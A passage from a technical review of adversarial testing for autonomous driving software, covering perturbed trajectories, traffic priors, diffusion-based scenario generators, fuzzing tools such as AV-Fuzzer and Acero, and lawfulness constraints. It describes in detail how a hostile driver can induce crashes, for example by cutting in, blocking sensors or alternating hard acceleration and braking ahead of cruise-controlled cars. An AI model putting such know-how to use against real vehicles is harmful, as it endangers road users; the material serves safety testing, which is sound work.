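The attack could shift the trajectory by up to one metre by default, but limiting deviations to 20 cm still raised the error on one dataset by 86%. In a separate case with a 50 cm limit, the attack made the model forecast a lane change that never happened, and the planning logic of Baidu's Apollo software would have responded by braking at 12 m/s². A version of the attack that could only query the model did about as well as one with full access.

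Cao, Xiao and colleagues (*AdvDO*, 2022) objected that dataset statistics make poor physical limits. The largest acceleration in nuScenes exceeds 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can reach, presumably because the recorded positions contain errors. Recordings of only two positions per second also miss what the car does in between. Cao and colleagues therefore fit a dense, drivable path through the recorded points, calculate the controls that would produce it, and alter those controls.

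They also reran the earlier search with realistic vehicle limits. The error of AgentFormer, a prediction model, rose only from 1.83 m to 1.88 m, compared with 2.34 m under the original limits. Their own method raised it to 3.39 m without breaking the realistic limits, and it raised errors by more than 50% on every model they tested. The earlier attack seems to have depended largely on the looser limits, but a better search could cause larger errors within the realistic ones.

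Yin and colleagues found that when an attack alters a car's controls, each change carries forward, so the altered path drifts from the original and may not join up with what the car does next. Their method first searches for a path shape that misleads the model, without requiring it to be drivable. A simulated driver then follows that shape at the car's average speed, steering towards a point about two seconds ahead, with a limit on how quickly the curvature can change. The path ends at the car's real next position. Average error rose by 120%. No trajectory needed more than 1.8 m/s² of acceleration, whereas about 10% of those from Zhang and colleagues' method needed more than 6 m/s². The fixed speed probably explains much of the difference in acceleration.

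Schumann and colleagues applied the same concern to the future part of the trajectory. An attacker might intend to turn left but drive as if going straight on. If that approach leaves the car unable to make the turn, the forecast of "no left turn" is correct and the attacker has deceived no one. The researchers therefore alter the past and future parts together and keep both close to the original manoeuvre.

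They tested this on 1,024 left turns that 16 people had made in a driving simulator, using a prediction model called Trajectron++. Methods that altered positions needed average accelerations above 30 m/s², about three times gravity, and turning radii under 5 cm. The average errors were:

| Attack on Trajectron++ | Average prediction error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.115 m |
| Positions altered freely | 4.045 m |
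| Zhang and colleagues' search | 3.073 m |
| Controls altered, past only | 1.030 m |
| Controls altered, past and future constrained | 0.250 m |

Making the attack realistic therefore removed most of its strength, whereas Cao and colleagues had found that a drivable attack could be stronger. Different sampling rates probably explain part of the disagreement. The simulator recorded ten positions per second and nuScenes only two, and at two per second a 10 cm shift implies an acceleration of just 0.8 m/s². The simulator data also included crashes with extreme accelerations, which loosened the statistical limits on the earlier search.

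The four works use related but different ideas of natural driving:

| Work | What natural motion requires | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | drivable, and normal rather than ruthless | dataset statistics; at most 1 m from the original path |
| Cao and colleagues | drivable, and close to the original behaviour | vehicle limits on the controls; penalties for nearing other cars and for straying by more than 1 m |
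| Yin and colleagues | drivable, smooth, and with the same intent | limited change of curvature; a fixed end point |
| Schumann and colleagues | drivable, and the same manoeuvre from start to finish | acceleration changed by at most 2 m/s²; at most 0.9 m from the original path |

None of these definitions includes a speed limit, a traffic light or a right-of-way rule. The 1 m allowance keeps a car of average width inside its lane only if it started in the middle, so a driver recorded 40 cm off centre could end up over the line. If the recorded driver was speeding, the altered trajectory will probably exceed the limit too.

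An attacker's motion can be natural without being lawful, as in Schumann and colleagues' most dangerous attack. The attacker approaches in a way that leads the prediction model to forecast a safe turn, then turns left into the path of an oncoming ego vehicle. Over 70% of the altered trajectories led to a collision with the ego vehicle, which kept a constant speed, and the model was still wrong 1.2 s before a possible impact. The motion is drivable and almost identical to a recorded turn, but a driver turning left must normally give way to oncoming traffic, so a court would probably blame the attacker.

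### Traffic priors and STRIVE

Staying close to a recorded trajectory limits an attack to small variations on what somebody already did. A *traffic prior*, a model that learns from recorded traffic which trajectories are likely, allows larger changes. A generator can use it to keep an invented manoeuvre within ordinary driving. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2022) introduced STRIVE, a generator built around this idea.

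STRIVE's traffic model represents how each car will drive over the next six seconds as a short list of numbers, a *latent vector*. One network reads the map and the last two seconds of traffic and estimates which vectors are likely for each car. A second network turns these vectors, one per car, into trajectories for all the cars together, so that the cars react to one another. This network outputs accelerations, which the bicycle model converts into motion, so even an unlikely vector gives a drivable path. Rempe and colleagues trained the model on nuScenes to reproduce the recorded cars' motion, with penalties for collisions and driving off the road.

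To generate a crash, STRIVE starts from the vectors that reproduce a recorded scene and adjusts them step by step:

```
minimise over the other cars' latent vectors:
     distance between the ego vehicle and the car nearest to hitting it
   + how unlikely the vectors are under the prior
   + how far the vectors have moved from the recorded scene
   + collisions among the other cars or with the edge of the road
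```

The attacker is chosen during the search, because the distance term gives the most weight to whichever car comes closest to the ego vehicle. STRIVE has no access to the planner's internals, so its traffic model includes an imitation of the ego vehicle, which STRIVE repeatedly refits to the planner's actual output.

STRIVE then searches for a likely path that lets the ego vehicle avoid the crash, holding the other cars to their new trajectories and adjusting only the ego vehicle's vector. If it finds none, it discards the scene. Because the search uses the attacker's whole future path, which no driver knows, finding a safe path shows that one existed but not that a careful driver would have found it.

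A simple rule-based planner crashed in 27.4% of the altered scenes, compared with 1.2% of the originals, and STRIVE found a way to avoid 86.8% of those crashes. These figures don't show how many of the crashes were the planner's fault. To test the prior, Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a search that used only the bicycle model, against an ego vehicle replaying its recorded path. With the prior, the attacker's average acceleration was 0.98 m/s² rather than 2.00 m/s², and it left the drivable area in 10.8% of scenes rather than 16.5%.

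STRIVE's prior keeps the surrounding traffic driving ordinarily but constrains the attacker least of all the cars. The training data contained no collisions, so a strong prior made it hard for any car to hit the ego vehicle. Rempe and colleagues therefore reduced the penalty for whichever car was about to hit it. Cao and colleagues show a STRIVE scene in which the attacker breaks traffic rules by driving in the wrong lane to reach the ego vehicle.

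### Diffusion models

More recent generators often use a *diffusion model*, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by gradually removing the noise. In *Challenger* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues presented one for testing planners that work from camera images. They trained it only on normal driving, so it has no built-in tendency to attack.

Challenger draws a batch of trajectories from the diffusion model, and a simulated controller drives each one through a bicycle model fitted to the chosen car. A scoring function penalises leaving the road and hitting anything, and rewards coming close to the ego vehicle. Challenger copies the better trajectories, adds some noise, removes it with the diffusion model and repeats the cycle. The scoring favours dangerous trajectories, and removing the noise tends to bring them back towards normal driving.

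Finally, Challenger discards any scene in which the attacker touches something or the ego vehicle could not have followed its recorded path safely. It renders the rest as video from six cameras. UniAD, a network that plans directly from camera images, had an average collision rate of 0.29% on the original recordings and 3.95% on the generated scenes. Xu and colleagues tested only in open loop, so these are collisions between a planned path and a fixed scene.

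This attacker stays closer to its traffic model than STRIVE's attacker does, and it never causes the crash by driving into the ego vehicle's recorded path. But the score contains no rule about speed, following distance or priority. The published examples include following closely, weaving between lanes in a traffic jam and blocking a lane. Human drivers do all of these things, but traffic law restricts or forbids several of them.

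### Attackers with a destination or a distorted sense of risk

Another way to get human-like motion is to give the attacker an intention that a human driver might have. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Adversarial Transfer of Driving Intentions*, represent a driver's intention as the place the driver is heading for. Their system, IntSim, first computes a path that meets the ego vehicle, stays on the road and respects limits on speed, acceleration and turning. Among such paths, it prefers those whose accelerations and jerks are most common in recorded driving. It then keeps only the path's end point, and a prediction model trained on real traffic fills in how a driver would get there.

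Removing parts of the system showed why both steps matter. These results are from nuScenes, with the ego vehicle replaying its recording:

| Version | Collisions | Attacker leaves the road at any point | Distance from recorded accelerations | Distance from recorded jerks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction model alone | 1.4% | 9.0% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Computed path alone | 45.6% | 16.0% | 0.05 | 0.81 |
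| Crude end point, prediction model | 75.9% | 24.1% | 1.91 | 6.07 |
| Full IntSim | 40.6% | 10.4% | 0.10 | 0.35 |

An attacker that only behaves like the average driver almost never causes a crash. Sending it to a crudely chosen end point causes the most crashes, but its driving becomes violent and erratic.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Driving Behavior Generation Incorporating Human Risk Cognition for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation*, model a driver who does not want to crash but misjudges the danger. They use *cumulative prospect theory*, a theory from behavioural economics in which people weigh gains, losses and probabilities in distorted ways. In their version, an event with true probability p carries the weight

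```
w(p)  =  p^η / ( p^η + (1 − p)^η )^(1/η)
```

where η = 1 means no distortion and smaller values mean more. With η = 0.9, a 90% chance of a crash feels like 87.5%. With η = 0.1, it feels like 0.3%.

In the test scene, the ego vehicle changes lanes in front of a faster car. The attacker learns by trial and error, with rewards for speed and penalties for crashing. Liu and colleagues compared four attackers on the same 1,600 starting positions. They sorted these into zones by what would cause a crash there, and counted a crash as "reasonable" if it came from misjudgement or error rather than obvious aggression or excessive hesitation.

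| Attacker | Crashes in 1,600 runs | Crash rate in the "reasonable" zone |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for crashing | 1,392 | 100% |
| Cautious, no distortion | 168 | 2.3% |
| Mild distortion (η = 0.9) | 167 | 31.3% |
| Strong distortion (η = 0.1) | 323 | 68.6% |

The attacker rewarded only for crashing also crashed in 76.7% of runs in the "crazy" zone, where a collision requires it to accelerate toward the ego vehicle from far away. The driver with strong distortion crashed there in 2.5%. The researchers drew the zones themselves, so the table measures agreement with their idea of a reasonable crash.

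The most effective setting, η = 0.1, is psychologically doubtful. Experiments with gambles usually put η around 0.6 or 0.7. At 0.1, the formula gives a 50% chance less weight than a 1% chance, which no plausible driver would do. Still, an attacker who keeps going while the ego vehicle cuts in may well be within the law, because the duty of care falls mostly on the vehicle changing lanes.

### Likely driving is not the same as lawful driving

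All these methods favour motion that resembles recorded traffic, but recorded traffic contains many offences. About 22% of the vehicles in the German motorway recordings exceeded a speed limit, and a model that learned this traffic accurately would generate speeding vehicles about as often.

An attack search increases the proportion of trajectories that break the speed limit. Suppose such a model proposes 100 trajectories and 22 of them are speeding. If extra speed makes a crash more likely, the most dangerous trajectory will often be one of those 22. The prior will not penalize it for speeding, because speeding is common.

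A prior can also exclude lawful moves because they are rare. A driver may have to stop for an animal, cross a solid line to pass a stalled lorry, or slow to walking pace because of a strange engine noise. A few hundred hours of city traffic include few such cases, so a model trained on that data rates these moves as improbable, and a hard limit, such as keeping only the 20 most likely moves in *SaFeR*, may remove them from the search.

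This loss matters to testers because planners trained on the same kind of data tend to fail in rare situations. In one Challenger scene, UniAD apparently treated a car overtaking in the right-hand lane as one turning right. Xu and colleagues attribute the mistake to training data in which most cars in that position turn. The prior therefore discourages some of the manoeuvres most likely to expose a fault.

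The two tests can run in parallel, with the prior measuring how plausible a trajectory is and explicit formulas checking whether it obeys traffic rules. Some recent generators use such formulas to guide a diffusion model directly.

### How researchers measure human-likeness

Most measures of realism compare generated motion with recorded motion, and each has a blind spot:

- **Likelihood under a traffic model.** Rempe and colleagues score the attacker by how improbable its latent vector is. STRIVE scores far better than the version without a prior, but it also optimises for likelihood under that same model, so the comparison favours it.
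- **Distance to the nearest recorded trajectory.** This doesn't depend on the generator's own opinion. STRIVE's attackers were 0.72 m from the nearest recorded path on average, and those without the prior were 0.97 m away. A rare but sensible manoeuvre scores badly.
- **Distributions of acceleration and jerk.** Huang and colleagues compare the generated values with recorded ones as a whole. Their computed path alone matched recorded accelerations best, yet it left the road more often than the full system did. Pooled values also ignore timing, so gentle braking on an empty road counts as normal because drivers brake just as gently for red lights.
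- **Leaving the road.** On the Waymo recordings, the human-driven cars that Huang and colleagues used as attackers already counted as off the road in 11.0% of scenes before any alteration. A generator's rate means little without that baseline.
- **Effect on other drivers.** Cao and colleagues estimate how much an altered trajectory changes the attacker's influence on the plans of cars within 5 m. The change was 1.34 for their main attack and 2.33 for Zhang and colleagues' search.

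Cao and colleagues also showed 50 of their altered trajectories, drawn with lanes and crossings, to five licensed drivers, who judged on average 2.2 of them (4.4%) to break a traffic rule. The drivers judged lawfulness, not whether a person would drive that way, and a path on a map does not easily reveal a short gap or speeding by a few km/h. Cao and colleagues give no matching figure for the unaltered recordings. Since recorded drivers break rules too, 4.4% could be higher or lower than the rate in ordinary traffic.

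## Searching for lawful attack manoeuvres in a simulator

Besides altering recorded traffic, researchers can produce an attacker's motion by running complete driving software in a simulator and trying throttle, brake and steering commands for the attacker until the ego vehicle does something unsafe. Song and colleagues did this with a tool called Acero, which found the 341 attacks mentioned earlier. Acero makes the attacker obey a short list of rules at every step, so its results also give some idea of how much such rules hinder a search.

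### Falsification and fuzzing

Engineers can check driving software against a formal requirement by verification or falsification. Verification tries to prove that the software meets the requirement in every situation, but it works only for relatively simple systems, according to *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024). Falsification looks for a single situation in which the software breaks the requirement. If the search finds none, the software may still break the requirement in a situation that wasn't tested.

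The robustness value makes falsification an optimisation problem, where the goal is to find inputs that push the value below zero. The value depends on a simulator and on software that the tester usually treats as a black box, so there is no formula to differentiate. Most methods therefore choose an input, simulate it, calculate the value and use the result to choose the next input. *Bayesian optimisation* builds a statistical model of how inputs affect the value and tests the most promising ones. The *cross-entropy method* keeps a probability distribution over inputs and shifts it towards those that came closest to a failure.

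Elimelech and colleagues also describe methods that build a run in short stretches, trying several small disturbances at each point and checking the requirement as they go. This works for requirements that must hold at every moment, such as "never leave the lane", but not for "eventually reach the destination", because an unfinished run can't break that. Acero builds its attacks in short stretches, and all its requirements must hold at every moment.

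*Fuzzing* comes from software security, where testers feed a program many altered inputs and watch for crashes. For a driving system, the input is a traffic scene, and a careless alteration may put two cars in the same spot. AutoFuzz, the tool introduced in *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), avoids this by following the grammar of the simulator's programming interface. A neural network then selects the scenes most likely to reveal new kinds of violation.

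Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *AV-FUZZER*, applied fuzzing to the manoeuvres of nearby cars. Their tool tries to minimise a quantity called the safety potential:

```
safety potential  =  distance the ego vehicle can travel without a collision
                     −  distance it needs for a comfortable stop
```

The safety potential is the length of free road minus the stopping distance, so 30 m of free road and a stopping distance of 35 m give −5 m. Each candidate scene lists what the surrounding cars do and when, such as changing lane or speeding up to a target speed. A genetic algorithm simulates a batch of scenes and favours those with a low safety potential. It makes new scenes by swapping cars between two old ones or by changing a single manoeuvre. When it finds a near miss, it searches close variants of that scene. If the search stops improving, the algorithm restarts from scenes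 unlike those already tried.

In 20 hours of simulation, AV-Fuzzer made Baidu's Apollo 3.5 crash 13 times. A method based on reinforcement learning caused five crashes in the same time, and random generation caused one. The 13 crashes fell into five types. Another 180 hours produced 46 more crashes but no new type, so the search had probably found every type it could with those manoeuvres in its two road settings.

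AV-Fuzzer does not require the surrounding cars to obey the law. In one type of crash, a car overtakes Apollo, cuts in closely and slows down, and Apollo runs into the back of it. The researchers blame Apollo for failing to keep a safe distance. Under the German reading, a driver changing lanes must leave a safe gap to the car behind, so the other driver may well have broken the law.

### What Acero asks of the ego vehicle and the attacker

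Acero's attacker is the hostile driver described earlier, who wants to avoid blame while making the ego vehicle hit someone or something else. Song and colleagues assume that this driver could follow the finished trajectory manually or program it into an automated car.

They derived seven requirements, which they call missions, from material published by the US road safety regulator, and wrote each as a temporal logic formula beginning with "always". The formulas measure either the distance to a place the ego vehicle must not enter or the time to collision (TTC):

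| Mission for the ego vehicle | What must always hold | Software | Simulated road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | Distance to the lane edge above zero | openpilot | Roundabout |
| Keep out of forbidden areas | Distance to the area above zero | Autoware | Roundabout |
| Follow the car ahead | TTC above reaction time plus stopping time | openpilot | Motorway |
| Respond to static obstacles | TTC above stopping time | Autoware | Junction |
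| Respond to cut-ins | TTC above stopping time | Autoware | Motorway |
| Respond to encroaching oncoming vehicles | TTC above stopping time | Autoware | Junction |
| Respond to pedestrians, cyclists and animals | TTC above stopping time | Autoware | Junction |

Openpilot steers and controls speed under human supervision, whereas Autoware is open-source software meant to drive unsupervised. Acero searches for violations of one mission at a time, because trying to cause a collision and a lane departure together would give the search conflicting guidance.

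The attacker has seven constraints of its own:

- It obeys traffic signals and signs, including speed limits.
- It never drives on the wrong side of the road.
- It never uses throttle and brake at the same time.
- It never uses more than 60% of full throttle, braking or steering.
- It never collides with other traffic.
- It keeps a minimum TTC to the car ahead.
- It keeps a minimum TTC when changing lane.

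All seven are hard constraints. Song and colleagues count only the first two as traffic laws, and chose them because they are much the same everywhere. The other five mainly keep the attacker safe and its driving unremarkable, although two of them overlap with legal distance requirements.

These constraints permit much that the formalised German rules forbid. Under a minimum TTC, the attacker may move in just in front of the ego vehicle as long as the attacker is not slower. The 60% cap is meant to prevent brake-checking (braking sharply to intimidate the driver behind), but a 60% brake command is probably much harder than the 2 m/s² that the German motorway formulas allow on an open road. None of the constraints depends on whether a better driver could have avoided the crash.

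### One step of the search

Acero starts a test by placing both cars at random positions and speeds and choosing the attacker's car from 27 models. It then works through a loop:

1. It divides the area that the attacker could reach next into a grid, picks a random point in each cell and works out the command that leads there.
2. It simulates one of these commands. If the attacker breaks a constraint, Acero discards the command. Otherwise it records the ego vehicle's robustness value and the distance between the cars.
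3. It rewinds the scene and tries the next command until it has tried them all.
4. It carries out the command that gave the lowest robustness value.
5. It repeats these steps until the ego vehicle violates its mission or until it reaches a limit on the number of commands. In the second case it starts again from new positions.

Several commands often lower the robustness value equally, for example when the attacker is too far away to affect the ego vehicle. Acero then picks the command that leaves the two cars closest together, so that later commands have more effect.

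Trying every cell at every step would be slow, so Acero narrows the search with an *attack guidance vector*, the change in the attacker's position relative to the ego vehicle that the last chosen command produced. Suppose the attacker is 3 m to the right of the ego vehicle and 10 m ahead, and the best command takes it to 2.5 m to the right and 11 m ahead. The vector is then 0.5 m to the left and 1 m forward, and in the next round Acero samples only from cells to the left and ahead. This kind of search, known as hill climbing, keeps going in the direction that last worked, so it can miss an attack that requires the attacker to do something apparently useless first.

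Rewinding the simulator puts the cars back where they were a moment earlier, but it doesn't reset the driving software's memory. Openpilot's camera model, for instance, uses earlier frames to interpret new ones, so after a simple rewind it would still hold frames from the attempt that was undone. Acero therefore restarts the whole scene and replays all the earlier commands up to the point it needs. For an attack of ten commands with four candidates at each step, this means simulating 220 commands instead of the 40 that a perfect rewind would need.

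A test took about 250 seconds on average with openpilot and 540 seconds with Autoware, which is slower to start. Generating a trajectory without guidance took about 4 seconds.

### What the search found

Song and colleagues ran 500 tests for each mission on a road with only the vehicles or people that the mission needed, and 500 more with extra road users and varied weather. In these 7,000 tests the ego vehicle violated its mission 341 times, or in 4.87% of cases:

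| Mission | Violations in 500 tests, minimal traffic | Violations in 500 tests, extra traffic and varied weather |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 63 | 38 |
| Keep out of forbidden areas | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the car ahead | 40 | 78 |
| Respond to static obstacles | 8 | 6 |
| Respond to cut-ins | 42 | 15 |
| Respond to encroaching oncoming vehicles | 9 | 13 |
| Respond to pedestrians, cyclists and animals | 17 | 12 |

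Openpilot had 219 violations in 2,000 tests (11%), and Autoware had 122 in 5,000 (2.4%). The two programs had different missions, so these rates don't show which is safer. Autoware never entered a forbidden area because it fixes its route before setting off.

In 57.8% of the violations the ego vehicle hit another vehicle, in 8.5% a pedestrian or cyclist, and in 7% a static object. In the other 91 cases openpilot left its lane without hitting anything. Extra traffic reduced total violations from 179 to 162, because other cars got in the attacker's way, but it nearly doubled the violations in car following.

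The attacker's starting position also mattered. In the cut-in tests with minimal traffic, 30 of the 42 successful attackers began between 12 and 17 m from the ego vehicle. Attackers that began closer tended to collide with it, which the constraints forbid, and those that began further away had no influence on it.

Many of the 341 violations are near-copies. Acero groups attacks whose paths have similar shapes, which gave 28 groups, 13 for openpilot and 15 for Autoware. The similarity threshold differs between missions, and the number of groups depends on the thresholds chosen.

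Song and colleagues tested how fragile the attacks were by repeating one from each group under 14 preset weather conditions. On average, attacks on openpilot worked in 36.8% of the conditions and attacks on Autoware in 22.9%. Four of the 28 attacks failed in all 14. Rain lowered the success rate, often because the attacker lost precision and crashed.

Song and colleagues also repeated the attacks in the original conditions with a random error of up to 5% in every command. About 25% worked against openpilot and 27% against Autoware, and they conclude that a human driver who can't follow the trajectory exactly could still succeed. But 5% is a small error for someone pressing a pedal, and about three-quarters of the replays failed. A person could, however, correct mistakes along the way, which a replay can't do, so a human driver's success rate could be higher or lower than these figures. An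 attack that works only once is still useful to a tester, who can trace the fault from the recording.

### Where the faults lay

Four of the researchers examined the driving logs by hand and assigned a cause to each of the 28 groups:

| Cause | openpilot | Autoware |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker blocked the sensors' view | 7 | 6 |
| Perception error | 6 | 4 |
| Planning error | 0 | 5 |

Only five of the 28 groups exploited a fault in the planner itself. In the "blocked view" cases, the software failed to detect an obstacle or detected it only about a second before the crash. The attacker's size probably mattered here. In the car-following tests with minimal traffic, 33 of the 40 successful attackers were trucks, although SUVs succeeded more often with extra traffic. A careful human driver might also have crashed in some of these cases.

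The "perception error" category is broad enough to include wrong predictions. In one case, Autoware stopped for a stationary police car in the road ahead when the attacker was absent. When the attacker swerved nearby, Autoware predicted that the attacker would turn right, attached that prediction to the police car and drove into the car. In an openpilot case, the attacker cut in over a reflective patch of motorway where glare had blinded the camera. The attack worked only when the sun was overhead and the road was wet.

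One of the planning errors the search found was a configuration mistake that a developer could fix in a minute, which is the kind of result testers want. Autoware's planner could slow down for an obstacle, but the distance over which it did so was set to zero by default, so the function was off. When Song and colleagues set the distance to 3 and repeated the same attack, the ego vehicle braked in time.

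### What guidance and constraints are worth

To measure what the robustness value contributed, Song and colleagues ran 700 tests in which the attacker chose commands at random within the constraints. They report 16 successes, a rate of 1.4%, but 16 of 700 is 2.3%. Guidance by the robustness value more than tripled the success rate if 1.4% is right, and roughly doubled it if 2.3% is. Guidance made hardly any difference in the mission about pedestrians and cyclists, because Autoware often failed to detect small moving road users whatever the attacker did.

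These are rates per test, and guided tests take much longer than unguided ones. With openpilot, about 20 unguided tests would take as long as one guided test if both need the same time to set up a scene. The guided search succeeded in 10.3% of its openpilot tests with minimal traffic, so an unguided search would find as many attacks per hour if just one in 200 of its tests succeeded. With Autoware, starting the software takes most of the time in either case, and the guided search looks clearly worthwhile.

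It is harder to measure how much the constraints limit the attacks. Song and colleagues switched them off and ran 100 extra tests of car following and cut-ins, again with minimal traffic. The attacker and the ego vehicle collided 24 times in the car-following tests and 27 times in the cut-in tests. With the constraints on, the success rates for the same two missions were 8% (40 of 500) and 8.4% (42 of 500).

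It is unclear whether the 100 extra tests were for each mission or for both together. If each mission had 100, the rates without constraints are 24% and 27%, about three times the rates with constraints. If the two missions shared the 100 equally, the rates without constraints are 48% and 54%, about six times as high.

Neither ratio isolates the effect of the traffic laws. The unconstrained attacker collided with the ego vehicle, but under the constraints the ego vehicle had to hit a third party. Forbidding the attacker to crash probably explains much of the difference. To measure the effect of the laws alone, a tester would have to drop only the two traffic laws and keep counting the same kind of crash.

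The comparison with AV-Fuzzer has a similar problem. AV-Fuzzer found seven of Acero's 28 groups of attacks, but it can test only car following and cut-ins, which account for 12 of the groups. It missed the other five of those 12 because it gives cars high-level instructions such as "change lane" and can't steer within a lane.

### Limits of the Acero experiments

The simulated ego vehicle had no automatic emergency braking, a separate system that brakes when a collision is imminent, because the simulators did not support it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that it might have prevented some of the crashes. They add that standard tests of the system cover only collisions ahead, that it often misses pedestrians and cyclists, and that a sudden stop may cause a crash from behind. Openpilot also had no human supervisor in these tests. On the road, a driver might notice the danger and take over.

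Acero attacked old versions of the software, openpilot 0.8.6 and Autoware 1.14.0. Openpilot ran on camera images alone, although on some cars it also uses radar. Song and colleagues could not test Apollo because its official simulator did not accept commands while a scene was running, and an unofficial link to CARLA moved the car by teleporting it.

None of the attacks was tried on a real road or test track. *DriveFuzz*, a fuzzing tool from 2022, found 30 new bugs in Autoware and in the CARLA simulator's built-in driver, plus three in the simulator itself. A crash in simulation is therefore not always the driving software's fault, and somebody has to read the logs to find the cause.

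### D4+ and freely chosen acceleration

Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *D4+*, gave the attacker more freedom over its speed but less room to move. Four cars drive in a line on a straight motorway in CARLA, with the attacker in front. The three behind it use adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed or a set gap to the car ahead. Traffic in the other lanes prevents them from changing lane. The attacker succeeds if

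```
eventually, two of the cars behind it come too close to each other
and always, the attacker keeps a safe gap to the car directly behind it
```

The weaker of the two parts determines the robustness value, so the search keeps trying to improve whichever part is further from success. Acero minimises the ego vehicle's robustness value, whereas D4+ maximises the attacker's.

In earlier versions the attacker followed a fixed pattern, such as one sustained stretch of braking. In D4+ it can choose any value between full braking and full throttle every six seconds, and a smooth curve connects the chosen values. Bayesian optimisation and the cross-entropy method searched for the best values, with 100 simulations for each combination of speed and gap.

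Against cars already at a steady speed, Bayesian optimisation found 1,840 successful attacks in a free search, with no fixed pattern, while no fixed-pattern search found more than 246. These totals aren't comparable because the free search covered more speeds and gaps. Assuming the gaps increased in one-metre steps, the success rates were about 47% for the free search and 31% for the best fixed-pattern search. In the free search, the cross-entropy method found fewer than half as many attacks as Bayesian optimisation, and the researchers suspect that 100 simulations were too few for it.

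The free search tended to settle on alternating hard acceleration and braking. The acceleration gave the attacker room, and the braking set off a chain reaction among the cars behind. When the attacker used fixed patterns and the cars kept gaps of 2 to 4 m, the car behind usually hit the attacker. Attacks from the free search worked best at gaps of 7 to 9 m and least well at 11 m or more, so Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues suggest 11 m as a safer setting.

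All these gaps are very short for the test speeds of 72 to 108 km/h. At 72 km/h, the German half-speedometer rule gives a following distance of 36 m. The cars behind the attacker were tailgating by that standard, so the results provide little evidence about cruise control at a normal following distance. The controller is also a textbook design, and the researchers leave tests on Apollo and Autoware for later.

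D4+ imposes no traffic rules on the attacker. The attacker can speed, and it can brake fully with nothing ahead, which would break the German formula on abrupt braking. D4+ improves the search, but its attacks do not have to follow even the short list of traffic rules that Acero imposes.

### Tests of newer driving software

Later tests cover newer software but do not repeat Acero's search. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), a newer version of openpilot kept a greater distance from the car ahead than an earlier version did. Even with no attack on its sensors, it still crashed in simulation when that car braked abruptly on a curve. It also failed to recognise a car only about 2 m away.

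Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results for a newer Autoware in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They tested Autoware.Universe, the successor to the version that Acero attacked, in a simulated copy of a University of Michigan test track. Autoware.Universe passed six of 14 basic tests. It avoided a collision in all 36 cut-in cases and all 40 car-following cases but crashed in 56% of the cases where another car turned left across its path.

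In a second experiment, Autoware.Universe drove laps among simulated cars that made dangerous manoeuvres far more often than real drivers do. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that Autoware.Universe would crash about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

Autoware could still be vulnerable to Acero's attacks despite these results. In the cut-in tests, the other car changed lane along a fixed curve at constant speed and did not adapt to Autoware's weaknesses. The tests also bypassed perception and gave Autoware the exact positions of everything around it. Blocked views and perception errors caused ten of the 15 groups of attacks that Acero found on Autoware, and most of those could not occur in this set-up.

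The surrounding cars did not have to obey the law either. In one crash, a car ran a red light while Autoware had a green one. In another failure, the other driver was lawful. Autoware had a green light but stopped in the middle of a junction for a car approaching a red light on the crossing road. Its prediction module ignores traffic lights and forecast that the other car would drive on. A search limited to lawful attackers could find this kind of fault.

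The same researchers also tested real cars without endangering anyone. A Lincoln running Autoware.Universe drove on the empty track while its software received the positions of virtual cars, and it crashed into some of them. For a Tesla with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5, they used robotic platforms carrying a dummy car or a dummy child. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five with the dummy car turning left across its path and five with the dummy child crossing the road. Ten cases are too few to say much about rare failures, and that version dates from 2024. An Acero-style search could also use virtual cars to test a real one, which would address the lack of road tests.

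*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* also reports tests of 20 autonomous driving systems in 15 scenarios, using real vehicles and virtual traffic. More than half of the systems failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, to oncoming traffic at junctions without signals, or to pedestrians on marked crossings. The researchers found these failures without any automated search, by designing the scenarios by hand to provoke such offences.

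Newer search tools also test Apollo. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) still uses AV-Fuzzer as a baseline. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) puts several autonomous vehicles in one scene and finds more speeding and red-light violations than an earlier tool did. Industry practitioners who discussed AutoFuzz for *From Research to Practice* (2026) found it promising, but many of their test scenes are recordings that they can't freely alter, and their systems can't yet run such searches at scale.

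## Building the rules into the trajectory generator

Acero keeps its attacker lawful by discarding every command that breaks a constraint, so it works as a filter. A generator can also charge a soft penalty for each violation, correct a trajectory while it is taking shape, or construct trajectories from a formal specification so that violations cannot arise. "Lawful" means something different under each:

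| Way of enforcing a rule | What goes in | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft penalty | A score for rule-keeping and a weight | Nothing about any single trajectory | The attack outweighs the penalty, or the penalty cancels the attack |
| Filter | Candidate trajectories and a pass-or-fail check | Every survivor passes the check | No candidate survives, or the check leaves out a rule |
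| Correction | A draft trajectory and the conditions it must meet | The result meets the conditions, if the correction succeeds | No solution lies near the draft, or the correction removes the danger |
| Synthesis | A formal specification and a model of the vehicles | Every output meets the specification, as far as the model is accurate | The model is too simple, or the computation takes too long |

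### Soft penalties and guided diffusion

Suppose a search scores a trajectory by its danger minus a penalty for speeding. Driving 3 m/s over the limit makes a crash more likely and adds 10 points for danger. If the weight is 1 point per m/s, the penalty is only 3 points, so the search chooses to speed. At 5 points per m/s, the penalty is 15 and the search stays within the limit. In another scene, speeding may add 20 points and the same weight would be too low, so no single weight suits every scene.

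Diffusion models made this approach popular because a user can apply the penalty while the model is generating. Zhong, Rempe and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation*, introduced CTG, which accepts rules written in STL. At each step, a diffusion model predicts a mean and a variance for a slightly less noisy trajectory. CTG works out how the car would move if it followed the mean, scores that motion against the rule, and calculates how the score would change with each control. It then shifts the mean:

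```
new mean  =  predicted mean  +  variance × gradient of the rule score
```

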